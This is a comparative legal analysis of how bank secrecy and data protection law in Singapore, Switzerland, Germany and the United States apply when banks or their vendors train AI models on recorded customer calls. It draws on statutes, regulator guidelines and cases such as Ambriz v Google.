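Section 40A of the Act defines customer information as any information relating to a customer's account, including a loan account, except information "not referable to any named customer or group of named customers". The PDPA instead covers personal data, which is data about an individual who can be identified from that data or from other accessible information.

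If a bank replaces the caller's name with a code but leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged, the transcript is probably personal data, because a neighbour could still recognise her from the details. Whether it is still customer information depends on what "referable" means. On a narrow reading, section 47 does not cover a transcript without a name. On a wider reading, the ban applies because the bank holds the key to the codes and can link the transcript to a named customer. The wider reading protects the customer better, and a bank that relied on the narrow one would risk a criminal conviction on an untested point.

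The raw recording is customer information on either reading, because agents normally check a caller's name before discussing a loan. Transcription comes before masking, so a bank that uses an outside transcription service discloses unmasked customer information and needs an exception for that step too.

### Staff, vendors and the word "solely"

Under the Third Schedule, even sharing customer information with a colleague is a disclosure that needs an exception. One exception lets an officer of the bank receive the information "solely in connection with" the performance of duties. Singapore Statutes Online's *Banking Act 1970* defines officers to include employees, and employees to include people seconded from another employer. Engineers whose job is to prepare calls for in-house training therefore qualify, and engineers seconded from a vendor probably do too.

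The outsourcing exception also uses the word "solely". A bank may disclose information to anyone it engages to perform outsourced operational functions, solely in connection with the performance of those functions. Answering customers' calls is plainly an operational function, and maintaining the software that helps staff answer them most likely is too. A vendor that tunes a private help-line model on the bank's instructions should therefore qualify. A prosecutor could object that building a new model is development, not the performance of an existing function, but the 2001 reform was partly meant to help banks outsource data processing, which favours the wider reading.

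Training a vendor's own models is not a permitted purpose for disclosure. If the contract lets the vendor use calls "to provide and improve its services", the bank is disclosing them partly for the vendor's own purposes. The bank would then probably commit the offence by handing over the calls, even if the vendor never trained on them. A bank has to check a vendor's standard terms for this kind of clause before accepting them.

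Vendors have their own duty under section 47(5). Anyone who receives customer information through the outsourcing exception must not disclose it further unless the Schedule authorises it or a court orders it. The duty continues after the contract ends and carries the same penalties. An article in the *Singapore Comparative Law Review 2019* gives two reasons for preferring a statutory duty to an implied contractual one: a bank can exclude the implied duty in its express terms, and the implied duty does not bind third parties.

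However, the vendor's duty covers disclosure, and training a model is a use of the information. A vendor might tune the bank's private model as agreed and then, against instructions, add the transcripts to the training data for its general product. If nobody new reads them, a further disclosure is hard to identify. Section 47(7) narrows this gap by allowing a company that receives information to share it only with those of its officers who need it for the authorised purpose. A tuning team that passed transcripts to a product team would probably be in breach. If the same engineers did both jobs, the bank would have to rely on its contract and on data protection law.

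The exception covers people whom the bank engages, so on a literal reading a vendor could not send the calls to a subcontractor's model to turn them into questions and answers. *Call2Instruct* used ChatGPT for this step. The bank could instead engage both companies directly. MAS can also set conditions for work done abroad, which matters because many AI vendors have their servers outside Singapore. Singapore Law Watch describes a notice, MAS 634, that required banks to notify the authority of every outsourcing arrangement that involved disclosing customer information.

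### Written permission

A customer can give written permission for disclosure to any recipient, including a vendor that trains its own products. A spoken "yes" at the start of a recorded call is not enough, although a tick in the bank's app probably is. The Schedule does not specify how detailed the permission must be. A bank might therefore try to include a broad permission in its mortgage application, but a borrower could argue that general words about service providers did not permit a software company to train on her calls.

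Signing would also leave the vendor with no duty under section 47(5) to keep the call confidential, because written permission is in the part of the Schedule that does not restrict further disclosure. A carefully drafted permission would impose that restriction by contract.

Only the customer's permission counts under section 47. The caller could let the bank pass on what she said about her husband's dialysis, because it relates to her account, and the bank would not have to ask him.

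### The July 2026 guidelines

The Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the PDPA, published its *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* on 20 July 2026 after a month of public consultation. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Baker McKenzie describes them as an interpretation of binding duties. Another firm, Rajah & Tann, expects them to play a key role in deciding whether an organisation has broken the PDPA (*Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, 2026).

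The 2026 rules apply to data that people give an organisation or generate by using its services, including recorded calls. Before training on such data, an organisation should consider whether it can rely on an alternative to express consent, such as deemed consent or an exception in the Act, like those for research and business improvement.

The business improvement exception lets an organisation use personal data without consent to improve its services or develop new ones, among other purposes. The organisation must not reasonably be able to achieve the purpose without identifiable data, and a reasonable person must consider the use appropriate. The exception also covers some sharing between related companies, but it does not let a bank give customer calls to an unrelated vendor for the vendor's own purposes.

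The first condition is hard to meet for a help-line model, which can learn how agents offer postponed payments without learning anyone's name. Fully anonymised data is outside the PDPA, so a bank needs the exception only for transcripts in which customers remain recognisable after masking. The bank would have to show that removing more detail would make those transcripts unsuitable for training. It could probably justify keeping the job loss, since a model needs examples of why customers fall into hardship to learn how to handle it. The dialysis would be harder to justify, because "an illness in the family" would teach the model much the same thing. The PDPA has no separate conditions for health information like those in Article 9 of the UK GDPR, but a reasonable person would probably think it less appropriate to train on a medical detail than on a missed payment.

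### What a training notice must contain

A bank with no alternative to consent must tell customers the purpose before asking for their consent. In the commission's view, a general statement that the bank may use personal data for "new product development" is not enough for large-scale training or fine-tuning. A customer may think it means market research or a new savings account, not AI.

The commission instead expects an "AI-specific notification" that explicitly lists developing an AI model as a purpose. According to Baker McKenzie, it must let people understand which types of data the organisation will use, how it will use them in training and what the model does. The commission also encourages organisations to explain how to refuse or withdraw consent. A sufficient notice from the mortgage bank might state that the bank uses recordings of calls to its hardship team to train an assistant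 that suggests replies to staff.

Rajah & Tann reports that the commission does not require a list or a standard format. The notice can appear in a privacy policy, in terms of service or in an app, and one notice can cover several models if it describes how they differ.

The rule about vague notices applies to activities that change a model's parameters or underlying capabilities. It should include methods that train only a few added parameters, because these still change the model's capabilities. A bank that only puts a transcript in a prompt is not training the model, although the commission supports organisations that choose to explain such uses too. It is less clear when fine-tuning counts as large-scale. A bank that tunes a model on a few hundred calls might argue that a general notice is enough, but an explicit one takes little extra effort.

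Banks with years of recordings cannot rely on the usual recorded announcement about "training purposes" as consent to fine-tuning, because it does not mention AI. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) explains that an organisation needs fresh consent when training departs materially from the original purpose, such that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate.

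### Opting out

Press coverage seemed to describe customers as having less control than the guidelines give them. Lee's (2026) Straits Times explainer, *When must firms inform customers about using their personal data*, used the example of a bank's AI assistant that might be trained on records of customers' phone calls and emails. Lee reported that the bank must issue an AI notice but does not have to offer an opt-out. According to Baker McKenzie, the notice is necessary only where the bank relies on consent.

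Under the PDPA, people can withdraw consent by giving reasonable notice, and the organisation must then stop using their data for that purpose. The commission encourages organisations to offer "a way to opt out" but does not require it. This is consistent with the right to withdraw if the phrase means a dedicated button or form, since a customer of a bank without one can still withdraw by writing to it. If the bank relies on the business improvement exception, the customer has not given consent, so she has none to withdraw. Under one form of deemed consent, an organisation notifies people and treats silence as agreement, but it must give them a reasonable time to object.

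The bank also cannot force the customer to agree. The guidelines restate the rule that an organisation must not make consent to AI training a condition of a service beyond what is reasonable to provide that service. Toh Ming Min, a lawyer Lee interviewed about insurance claims assistants, asked whether the training is necessary for the service the customer signed up for. A bank can provide a mortgage without training a model on the borrower's calls, so the borrower can refuse and keep the mortgage.

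Withdrawal has less effect once training is over. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), when people ask to see or correct their data after training, the commission expects organisations to consider each request and grant it where reasonable, as with records in a searchable store. The commission also encourages organisations to remove personal data from training datasets before the next training run. They should adopt methods for removing inaccurate data from models as the technology matures, and can filter outputs in the meantime.

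What the wife said about her husband is as hard to use under these rules as it is in England. His illness is his personal data, and her consent does not cover it, so the bank would have to remove the information or rely on an exception to use it.

### Which law prevails

Under section 4(6) of the PDPA, the Act's data protection rules do not affect obligations that other laws impose, and any other written law prevails if they conflict. A bank that satisfies the business improvement exception may use a call without consent, but the exception does not let it disclose the call to anyone whom section 47 of the Banking Act excludes.

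The Banking Act also prevails where this helps the bank, so if section 47 permits disclosure to an outsourced vendor, the bank can disclose even where the PDPA would require consent. The Third Schedule authorises only the transfer, not training, so the bank still needs consent or an exception to tune the model on the call.

A vendor that customises a system for a bank is a data intermediary, the PDPA's term for a company that processes data on another's behalf. Its main duty is to protect the data, while the bank is primarily responsible for complying with the Act. But if the vendor collects data from its clients' systems to develop its own models, it must comply with all of the Act's obligations itself.

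### The Monetary Authority's guidelines on AI risk

On 7 October 2026, MAS issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They set out what MAS expects when it supervises a bank and add no exception to section 47. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountability. Banks should also manage risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, including those from third-party AI, in proportion to how they use AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on life cycle controls apply from October 2028.

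The expectation about third parties matters most for conversation logs. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), institutions will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop, operate or provide. That should apply both to a bank that buys a model trained on other banks' calls and to one that supplies calls for training. If the model's output to a customer included something said on another bank's hardship line, the bank that bought the model could not leave the explanation to the vendor.

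Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that MAS's consultation draft of November 2025 listed leakage of customer data to third-party generative AI tools among the privacy risks. In the draft, MAS also expected banks to have adequate controls, depending on the risk, when they take on, develop and deploy third-party AI, according to Baker McKenzie. Two industry handbooks published in March 2026 offer practical methods.

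### The mortgage call in Singapore

The table assumes that the bank has a general privacy notice and that the caller has signed nothing about AI.

| Use | Section 47 of the Banking Act | Personal Data Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| In-house training | No breach if only staff who need the call for their work handle it | Business improvement exception possible after careful masking; otherwise consent with an AI-specific notice |
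| Vendor-hosted tuning | Probably allowed as outsourcing if the vendor works solely for the bank | As for in-house training, with the vendor as data intermediary |
| Vendor's own training | Offence without written permission | Consent needed, with a notice that covers the vendor's product |
| Leak through output | Possible offence if the output can be referred to a named customer | Possible breach of the duty to protect data |

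The closest example in Lee's explainer to a vendor's own training is an online shop that has used customers' purchase histories to recommend products. If the shop then uses those histories to train a model that it will license to other businesses, this is a new purpose and needs a separate AI-specific notice. A bank whose vendor wanted to train a commercial product on mortgage calls would need the same kind of notice and the written permission that section 47 requires. In practice, the vendor could train only on the calls of customers who chose to give that permission.

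Section 47 is clearer than English law about leaks inside the bank. Suppose an internal assistant names a caller and mentions her husband's dialysis to an employee who lives on her street. If the employee did not need this information for work, the exception for staff does not apply. A leak to another customer would plainly be a disclosure to "any other person". The words "in any way" are wide enough to include a model's answer, although no court has decided whether a bank commits the offence when it did not know what the model had retained.

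An answer that gives no name but describes a family near the closed mill, with a father on dialysis and a mortgage in arrears, may not be referable to a named customer. The bank might then escape section 47 even though every neighbour would know who the family was. The PDPA would still apply because the neighbours can identify the family. It requires the bank to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data and lets individuals sue for loss they suffer directly from a breach. The husband could rely on this as well as his wife, since the Act does not require him to be a customer.

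## Switzerland: when an AI vendor counts as the bank's agent

Switzerland, like Singapore, makes it a crime to disclose what a bank knows about its customers, but the Swiss Banking Act does not list outsourcing as a permitted disclosure. A Swiss bank that wants to send the mortgage call to a vendor must argue that the vendor is its agent, someone who carries out a task on the bank's behalf, and that sharing a secret with an agent does not disclose it to an outsider. This argument works fairly well for a vendor that tunes a private model for the bank, but it probably fails for one that uses the call to train its own products.

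### What Article 47 punishes

Article 47 of the *Swiss Federal Act on Banks and Savings Banks* applies to a bank's directors, employees, agents and liquidators, and to the staff of its auditors. They commit an offence if they disclose a secret that they were entrusted with or noticed in that role. Intentional disclosure carries up to three years in prison or a fine, and up to five years if the offence enriched anyone. Careless disclosure carries a fine of up to CHF 250,000. The duty continues after a person leaves the bank and after the bank loses its licence. Federal and cantonal rules on giving evidence or information to the authorities take precedence over it.

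Swiss lawyers often call the protected information client identifying data, meaning data that reveals, directly or combined with other sources, who a bank's customer is. Morscher, Staub and Eichenberger (2025), in *TMT 2025*, describe bank secrecy as a ban on disclosing such data to third parties in Switzerland or abroad. A recording in which the mortgage caller gives her name clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether secrecy covers the husband's dialysis. Article 47 protects secrets entrusted to bank staff without specifying whose secrets, so on a plain reading it does, but the usual focus on identifying clients does not fit someone who has no account.

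A customer can waive secrecy. Article 47 does not prescribe a form for the waiver, whereas Singapore requires it in writing. The Swiss Bankers Association's non-binding *Cloud Guidelines* (2025) advise a bank to decide, before using a cloud service, whether it needs a waiver. The association considers one necessary if the bank cannot rule out disclosure to unauthorised people "with near certainty". Steiner-Müller's *Cloud services for banks and securities firms (Part 2)* (2025) separates the need for a waiver from two other points a bank must check: whether it has told its customers about the outsourcing, and whether they have agreed to it if their agreement is necessary.

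### A secret that nobody reads

In 2018 the Federal Supreme Court decided a trade secrets case in which technical drawings had ended up in waste paper. No employee of the company concerned had taken note of them. The court ruled out a conviction for a completed offence because disclosure is complete only when an outsider learns the secret. Deliberately making a secret accessible can still be a criminal attempt.

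*Use of Cloud Offerings by Banks* (Laux, Hofmann and colleagues, 2019) applies this ruling to bank secrecy, as does the bankers' association. If a cloud company stores a bank's data and nobody there reads it, the bank has disclosed nothing. A bank could try to extend the argument to training, which is largely automatic. The vendor's software would adjust the model's parameters using the mortgage call without anyone learning about the mill or the dialysis.

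This is a weak basis for sending calls to a vendor. Engineers usually read samples of the training data to check the transcription and masking, and again when the tuned model gives strange answers. Even if no engineer read the data, the model might later reveal the secret by repeating part of a call to an outsider.

### Why a vendor can be an agent

Only the people listed in Article 47 can commit its basic offence, and Parliament added agents to that list in 1971. The government had explained in 1970 that the change should cover, in particular, computer centres that process data electronically for banks. In an opinion published by the bankers' association, Laux and colleagues argue that agents therefore owe the same secrecy as employees, and that the bank may share secrets with them as it does with employees. They read "agent" as covering any type of service, and note that a cloud company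 provides much the same service as a computer centre did in 1970.

Hiring a company does not automatically make it an agent in this sense. In a 2015 case about an outside expert, the Zurich High Court considered that a contract to work for a bank is not enough to let the bank pass on secrets. Laux and colleagues therefore want an explicit agreement that brings the provider within the bank's circle of secrecy and imposes security measures. The bank must also understand the provider's systems well enough to control what happens to its data, and should restrict access more tightly for more sensitive information, such as a call about an illness.

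Four conditions emerge from the opinion and the association's guidelines:

- The bank has a genuine interest in using the provider. A legal commentary cited in the opinion accepts better service or lower costs.
- The provider supports the bank's own business.
- The bank has the right to instruct the provider.
- The bank has not promised its customer anything different.

The association states the last condition more loosely, advising banks to consider their contracts and what their customers expect. If the agent on the mortgage call promised that only the hardship team would hear about the dialysis, using a vendor that met the other three conditions would still be a problem, at least under the contract.

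Laux and colleagues argue that customers implicitly consent to the way a bank organises its work, including its use of outside specialists, but only as far as they could and should expect it. An English bank could not easily argue this after *Turner*, where the court refused to infer consent from a practice the customer did not know about. Swiss customers probably expect their bank to use outside computer companies, but they are less likely to expect those companies to train AI models on their phone calls.

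The association represents banks, and the law firm behind the opinion advises both banks and cloud companies, so neither document comes from a neutral party. When the opinion appeared, no Swiss court had decided whether moving customer data to a cloud provider is a disclosure. The 1970 explanation is still good evidence for the main point because it shows that the government had outside data processors in mind.

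### The dispute over agents abroad

Many AI vendors run their models outside Switzerland. According to Laux and colleagues, most legal writers in 2019 thought that a bank could not treat a foreign provider as an agent in the same way as a Swiss one. A leading commentary argued that Swiss authorities cannot in practice prosecute an agent abroad. In its view, a bank may reveal customer relationships to such an agent only for weighty reasons, such as joining an international payment system.

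The opinion rejects this view, mainly because Article 47 does not distinguish between agents in Switzerland and agents abroad. Swiss criminal law does not allow punishment without a clear legal basis, so a court should not add the distinction. Laux and colleagues also cite a 2015 decision of the Zurich District Court on medical secrecy. A small practice without a secretary had used an outside typing service, and the court treated the service as the doctor's assistant even though it did the work in Germany. The decision is especially relevant to conversation logs, since a transcription vendor does much the same work as that typing service.

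They also make a weaker argument, that Parliament wanted in 1934 to keep bank data from foreign states, whereas Switzerland now sends account data abroad automatically for tax purposes. But a treaty that gives tax authorities an account balance does not mean that a private company abroad may be given the reason a customer missed a mortgage payment. They also concede that no bank had used the argument to move secret data to a data centre in, for example, India.

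The Swiss Bankers Association now accepts foreign providers and their subcontractors as agents, with extra precautions. Staff abroad should see readable customer data only as needed to run the cloud securely and reliably, and only for narrowly defined times and purposes. The provider should log this access and be able to stop it immediately. Foreign authorities still count as outsiders, so if a foreign court or agency could obtain the data, the bank must prevent this with near certainty, make sure the authority could not identify any customer, or find another justification, such as the customer's consent.

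These precautions suit a technician who repairs a server better than an engineer abroad who reads transcripts to improve a model, because that work is not part of operating the cloud. A bank that wanted to follow the guidelines closely would prepare the data in Switzerland and send out only masked text.

### Vendor-hosted tuning

Neither the opinion nor the guidelines discuss fine-tuning, so applying the four conditions to it is an inference. A vendor that tunes a private help-line model can meet all four. The bank wants a better help line, the model serves the bank's own customers, the bank decides what the vendor does with the calls, and most banks will not have promised to keep calls away from suppliers. The contract should also require the vendor to delete the transcripts when the work is done.

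Often the vendor passes the data to another company that supplies the underlying model. Unique's *Event recap* (2026), an AI vendor's account of a discussion with the law firm Walder Wyss, recommends that contracts require confidentiality and limit data use at every level, down to the model provider. This is easier to arrange in Switzerland than in Singapore, where the outsourcing exception, as worded, covers only companies the bank itself engages.

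Masking can make the agent argument unnecessary. The association considers that data with codes in place of names may no longer be customer data for a recipient that has no key. The lawyer David Rosenthal describes a similar test for Swiss data protection law in *Das neue Datenschutzgesetz* ("The new data protection act"), a 2023 presentation. The test is whether a company and its staff could identify someone, including from outside sources they might have an interest in using.

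An engineer at a foreign vendor could look up the closed paper mill but would be unlikely to find the family, whereas the caller's neighbour would recognise them at once. The same masked transcript may therefore be harmless at the vendor but identify the caller when the finished model repeats it to a customer in her town. Masking designed only to keep the vendor's staff from identifying callers does not address this risk.

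### A vendor that trains for itself

If the vendor uses the calls to improve a product that it sells to other lenders, it is working for its own business, and the bank no longer controls what they are used for. The bank also cannot instruct the vendor to remove the calls from the model's parameters. The argument that the vendor is the bank's agent should therefore fail. No Swiss court or authority appears to have decided this, but several law firms have come close to saying it.

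VISCHER (2025), from the firm where Rosenthal is a partner, considers it generally unacceptable for an AI provider to use a company's personal or confidential data for its own purposes, such as training. VISCHER (2026) accepts automatic filters that check prompts for abuse, provided that the vendor does not read the text or process it further for other purposes. Schellenberg Wittmer (2026) discusses lawyers, whose secrecy rules rely on a similar concept of the auxiliary. It considers an AI provider likely to qualify as an auxiliary only if its contract binds it to professional secrecy and technical barriers stop it from accessing or reusing the data.

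Lower costs count as a genuine interest, so a vendor could argue that its own training also serves the bank by bringing it a better product or a discount. But a genuine interest is only one condition, and a discount in exchange for customers' calls looks more like a sale than outsourcing.

The vendor's own criminal liability depends on how it came to use the calls. In an English translation by the accounting firm KPMG, Article 47 appears to punish anyone who uses confidential information for their own benefit. The parallel offence in the *Federal Act of 15 June 2018 on Financial Institutions* (2018) covers only the use of a secret that someone has already disclosed unlawfully. Reading Article 47 in the same narrow way fits its history better, because its extension in July 2015 followed several cases in which bank employees had stolen customer data and sold it (Winston & Strawn, 2015).

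On that reading, a vendor that lawfully receives calls for tuning and then secretly reuses them may not be liable under Article 47 until an outsider learns something from them. The bank would have to sue for breach of contract. If the bank agrees to the reuse from the start, the vendor is not its agent for that purpose. The bank's staff then risk prosecution once anyone at the vendor reads the calls, and so does a vendor that knowingly exploits them. To avoid this, the bank would need a waiver from each customer that mentions the vendor's training of its own models.

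### Training in-house and leaks

Rosenthal discusses a bank that records customer conversations, transcribes them with software and uses them to build a model that can talk to customers. He thinks bank secrecy usually doesn't prevent a bank from reusing customer data. This makes sense for in-house training because the staff who handle the calls are already inside the circle of secrecy, although customers can expect the bank to limit access to those who need it.

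His other conditions for this example are stricter. The bank needs consent to record the conversation in any case, under a separate provision of the Criminal Code. It must generally announce that it will transcribe the calls and train on them. Because the aim is a general model and not a decision about one customer, data protection law can allow the training, but the bank should anonymise the data as soon as it can. It must also make sure that nobody can extract information about identifiable customers from the model, including attackers who, like the neighbour, already know something about them.

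Article 47 is stricter on leaks than the English law of confidence because it punishes carelessness. The Swiss Bankers Association argues that banks need only prevent what is foreseeable and what due care would avoid. In 2023, Rosenthal warned a financial-industry audience that models are not automatically anonymous, so a bank would struggle to argue that a leak from a model trained on unmasked calls was unforeseeable.

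The table assumes that the mortgage caller has agreed to the recording but has not waived secrecy.

| Use | Article 47 of the Banking Act | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Probably no offence if only staff who need the call handle it | Possible with notice and early anonymisation |
| Vendor-hosted tuning | Probably no offence if the vendor meets the agent conditions | Possible with a suitable contract and notice |
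| Vendor's own training | Probably an offence once someone at the vendor reads an identifiable call | Hard to justify, especially for health details |
| Leak through output | Offence if the bank was careless and an outsider can identify the customer | Likely breach |

### What the supervisor expects

Switzerland has no AI statute, and the government decided in February 2025 not to propose a general one. The main regulatory statement for banks is *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024) from FINMA, the Swiss financial market supervisor. It applies existing risk management rules to AI and does not discuss bank secrecy or training on customer conversations.

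FINMA observed that institutions sometimes had trouble finding out whether a product they bought contained AI, and which data and methods it used. A bank in that position cannot know whether its call-centre software is learning from customers' conversations. FINMA checked whether institutions that outsource AI had added tests, controls and contract clauses on responsibility and liability, and had made sure the supplier had the necessary skills. It also warned of growing dependence on a few suppliers of models and cloud services, which leaves a bank less able to refuse a vendor's standard terms.

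When a bank outsources an important function, separate FINMA rules require it to have the right to instruct and audit the provider. The right to instruct is also one of the conditions for treating the provider as the bank's agent, so a contract that meets FINMA's rules helps to satisfy Article 47. An article on Mondaq reports that about half of the roughly 400 institutions in a FINMA survey published in April 2025 already used AI, and that 91 per cent of those used generative tools.

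### Germany's rule for professionals

Germany has written a similar exception into its criminal law, but for different institutions. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code punishes doctors, pharmacists, psychologists, lawyers, notaries, tax advisers, auditors and some other professionals who disclose secrets without authority. It also covers the staff of private health, accident and life insurers. Private banks are not on the list, so a German mortgage customer depends mainly on her contract and data protection law. Publicly owned savings banks are a harder case, because the section also applies to public officials.

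Since 2017, these professionals have been allowed to share secrets with outside helpers as far as necessary to use their services. They must bind the helper to secrecy, and they commit an offence if they fail to do so and the helper then discloses a secret. The helper can also face prosecution. This necessity test is stricter than the genuine interest that Swiss writers require of a bank. If the caller had told her story to a German clinic, the clinic could let a vendor tune a private model on the recording only if the vendor needed it for that work. It would be very hard to justify letting the vendor train its own products on the recording, since the clinic can use the vendor's service without that.

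## United States: financial privacy rules and lawsuits over vendors that learn from calls

Unlike Singapore and Switzerland, the United States has no general federal crime of breaching bank secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Privacy vs. Bank Secrecy* (2026) explains that the U.S. Bank Secrecy Act, despite its name, requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions to the government. The main federal privacy law for bank customers, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, lets a bank share a customer's information with an outside company if the bank has notified her and she has not objected. Customers cannot sue under that Act, so people who object to AI vendors on their calls have mostly relied on state wiretap laws, especially California's.

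### What Regulation P protects

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applies the Act to banks through *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011), whose current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code. The regulation protects people who obtain financial products for personal, family or household purposes. It covers a family's mortgage but not a shop owner's business loan.

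The rules protect "nonpublic personal information", which includes whatever a consumer tells a bank to obtain a financial product and whatever else the bank learns about her while providing it. One of the regulation's examples is information that a consumer provides in connection with servicing a loan, which covers both the mill closure and the dialysis. She has the right to object, but her husband does not unless he is also a borrower.

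The regulation excludes information that does not identify a consumer, such as "blind data" without names, addresses or account numbers. A bank could therefore mask the mortgage call, treat it as blind data and give it to a vendor for any purpose. A customer could argue that the transcript still identifies her if her neighbours would recognise her from it. But the regulation's examples of identifiers are all obvious, which favours the bank. A masked transcript that is still personal data in Britain or Singapore may fall outside the American rule.

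Regulation P mainly limits disclosure to companies outside the bank's corporate group. It does not restrict how a bank uses its own recordings, so it does not prevent in-house training. The bank may also share calls with a sister company, although the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits some sharing within a group.

### Notice and silence

Before a bank gives protected information to an outside company, it must normally describe the sharing in a privacy notice, explain how the customer can opt out and allow a reasonable time to do so. In one of the regulation's examples, 30 days from mailing the notice is reasonable. If the customer does nothing, the bank may share the information. In Singapore, the bank would need the customer's written permission unless a statutory exception applied.

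The notice must be in writing, or electronic if the customer agrees. Spoken notice over the phone is not enough, so the announcement at the start of a recorded call does not count. If the bank's existing notice does not cover sharing with AI vendors, the bank must send a revised one and offer a new chance to opt out. The customer can also opt out later, and that choice covers information the bank collected earlier. The regulation does not address models that a vendor has already trained on that information.

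Under the exception for service providers, a bank can give information to a company that performs services or functions on its behalf without offering customers an opt-out. The bank must have given its customers the general privacy notice, and its contract must bar the company from using or disclosing the information for any other purpose. Vendor-hosted tuning fits this exception well because the vendor builds a model that only the bank will use.

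Another exception covers disclosures that are needed to process a transaction the customer has requested, or that are made in connection with servicing her account. Disclosures to an outside call centre that arranges postponed mortgage payments would qualify. Other exceptions cover disclosures made to prevent fraud, to resolve customers' enquiries or with the customer's consent.

### Whether a vendor may train its own model

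The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* allows a company that receives information under the processing, fraud or other general exceptions to use it only for the activity that justified the disclosure, or for closely connected purposes such as answering a subpoena. In the regulation's example, a company that receives a customer list to process accounts may not use the list for its own marketing. Under the service-provider exception, the contract the bank must sign imposes much the same limit.

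Training a general model looks like the marketing in that example. The vendor received the mortgage call to help the bank serve a borrower, but it would use the call to build a product it sells to other lenders.

The processing exception covers any "usual, appropriate or acceptable method" of servicing an account, but the method must still serve the customer's product or the business it belongs to. Improving an assistant for a competing lender does not do that, even if learning from calls is becoming usual in the vendor's industry. A vendor might argue that it cannot separate the bank's benefit from that of other clients, because they all use one model and any improvement reaches the bank too. However, it could tune a separate model for the bank.

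Listing "improving the vendor's services" as one of the purposes in the contract would not help much either, because the service-provider exception applies only to work done for the bank, and the parties cannot widen it by agreement. A vendor that trains a shared fraud detector has a better case, because preventing fraud has its own exception and the regulation does not expressly limit that exception to fraud against one bank.

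The result changes if the bank gives customers notice and a chance to opt out instead of using an exception. The recipient then faces limits on passing the information on, but not on using it. In the regulation's example, a company that obtains a list this way may use it for its own purposes. Under federal law, a vendor could therefore train its general product on the calls of every customer who received the notice and did not opt out. If the product later repeated part of a call to another lender's staff, the vendor might be breaking the limit on redisclosure.

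Regulators enforce these rules by examining banks, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they also supervise banks' relationships with outside providers. A caller whose bank skips the notice can complain to a regulator but cannot claim damages under the Act.

### State law after Tournier

Regulation P leaves stricter state laws in place. California's Financial Information Privacy Act, for example, requires a customer's explicit consent before most disclosures to unrelated companies, so a bank there cannot treat silence as consent to them.

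Some state courts have also adopted the English duty from *Tournier*. In *Peterson v Idaho First National Bank* (1961), a bank gave a customer's employer information about his account. The Idaho Supreme Court rejected his claim for invasion of privacy because the bank had not made the information public. But it held that the bank had impliedly promised not to disclose information about the account unless the law or the customer authorised it. This rule omits the *Tournier* exception for the bank's own interests, the one a bank would most like to rely on when it wants a better model.

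Not all American courts go this far. In *Graney Development Corp. v Taksen* (1978), a New York court declined to extend the duty of confidentiality to borrowers, reasoning that a loan does not create the relationship of trust that a deposit does. A mortgage caller in a state that follows *Graney* would have no implied promise of confidentiality to enforce.

### Who counts as a party to the call

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 prohibits tapping a telephone line, learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties, using information obtained in either way, and helping someone else do any of these things. Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without everyone's consent. An injured person can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, according to PPC Land, an advertising-industry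 news site. The customer in the English case *Primary Group* received £5,000, but at $5,000 per violation, 100,000 callers with one violation each could claim $500 million under the California law.

A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so section 631 exempts the parties. The order in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the two older state cases that define the exemption. In *Rogers v Ulrich* (1975), a man who recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to other people was not liable under the section. In *Ribas v Clark* (1985), a woman let someone listen secretly to a call with her former husband, and the California Supreme Court allowed his claim against the listener. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from relaying it live to an "unannounced second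 auditor", whether a person or a machine.

A bank is a party to its own calls, but lawsuits dispute whether the vendor whose software transcribes them is a third party. Courts decide this using either the extension test or the capability test.

Under the extension test, a vendor that only provides a tool is part of its client, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. It becomes a third party only if it uses the data for itself. In *Graham v Noom* (2021), a federal court treated a company whose software replayed visitors' actions on a website as an extension of its client, because nobody alleged that the company used the recordings for itself.

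The capability test requires only that the vendor could use the data for its own purposes. The court in *Javier v Assurance IQ* (2023) reasoned that section 631 already penalises use in a separate clause, which would be largely redundant if eavesdropping also required use. It added that the judges in *Ribas* had not asked what the listener intended to do with the information. The test's breadth is a problem. Almost any company that stores recordings could train on them, so the test can treat a vendor that never does so the same as one that does.

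### *Ambriz v Google*

In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, Misael Ambriz sued Google after calling the phone company Verizon, which used Google Cloud Contact Center AI. The product can answer callers itself, or listen to a call, transcribe it and suggest replies to a human agent. The federal court dismissed his first complaint in 2024 but let him amend it. According to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*, the amended complaint also covered calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot. The callers alleged that they had not known Google was listening.

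In February 2025 the court refused to dismiss the new version. ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, describes Google's defences in *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google argued that its software, not the company, had done the listening, but the court held that a corporation is a legal person and acts through its technology. Google also denied intercepting calls in transit, but the court pointed to allegations that the product identified callers' intentions and transcribed their words in real time. The court also rejected the argument that the statute might not cover calls from mobile phones, reasoning that a smartphone is a telephone instrument.

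Google's main defence was that it was an extension of its clients, since its terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes only with a client's permission. The court adopted the capability test, under which it matters whether Google could use the data this way, even if it never did. Because the terms let Google use the data once a client agreed, the court found it plausible that Google had the technological capability to do so.

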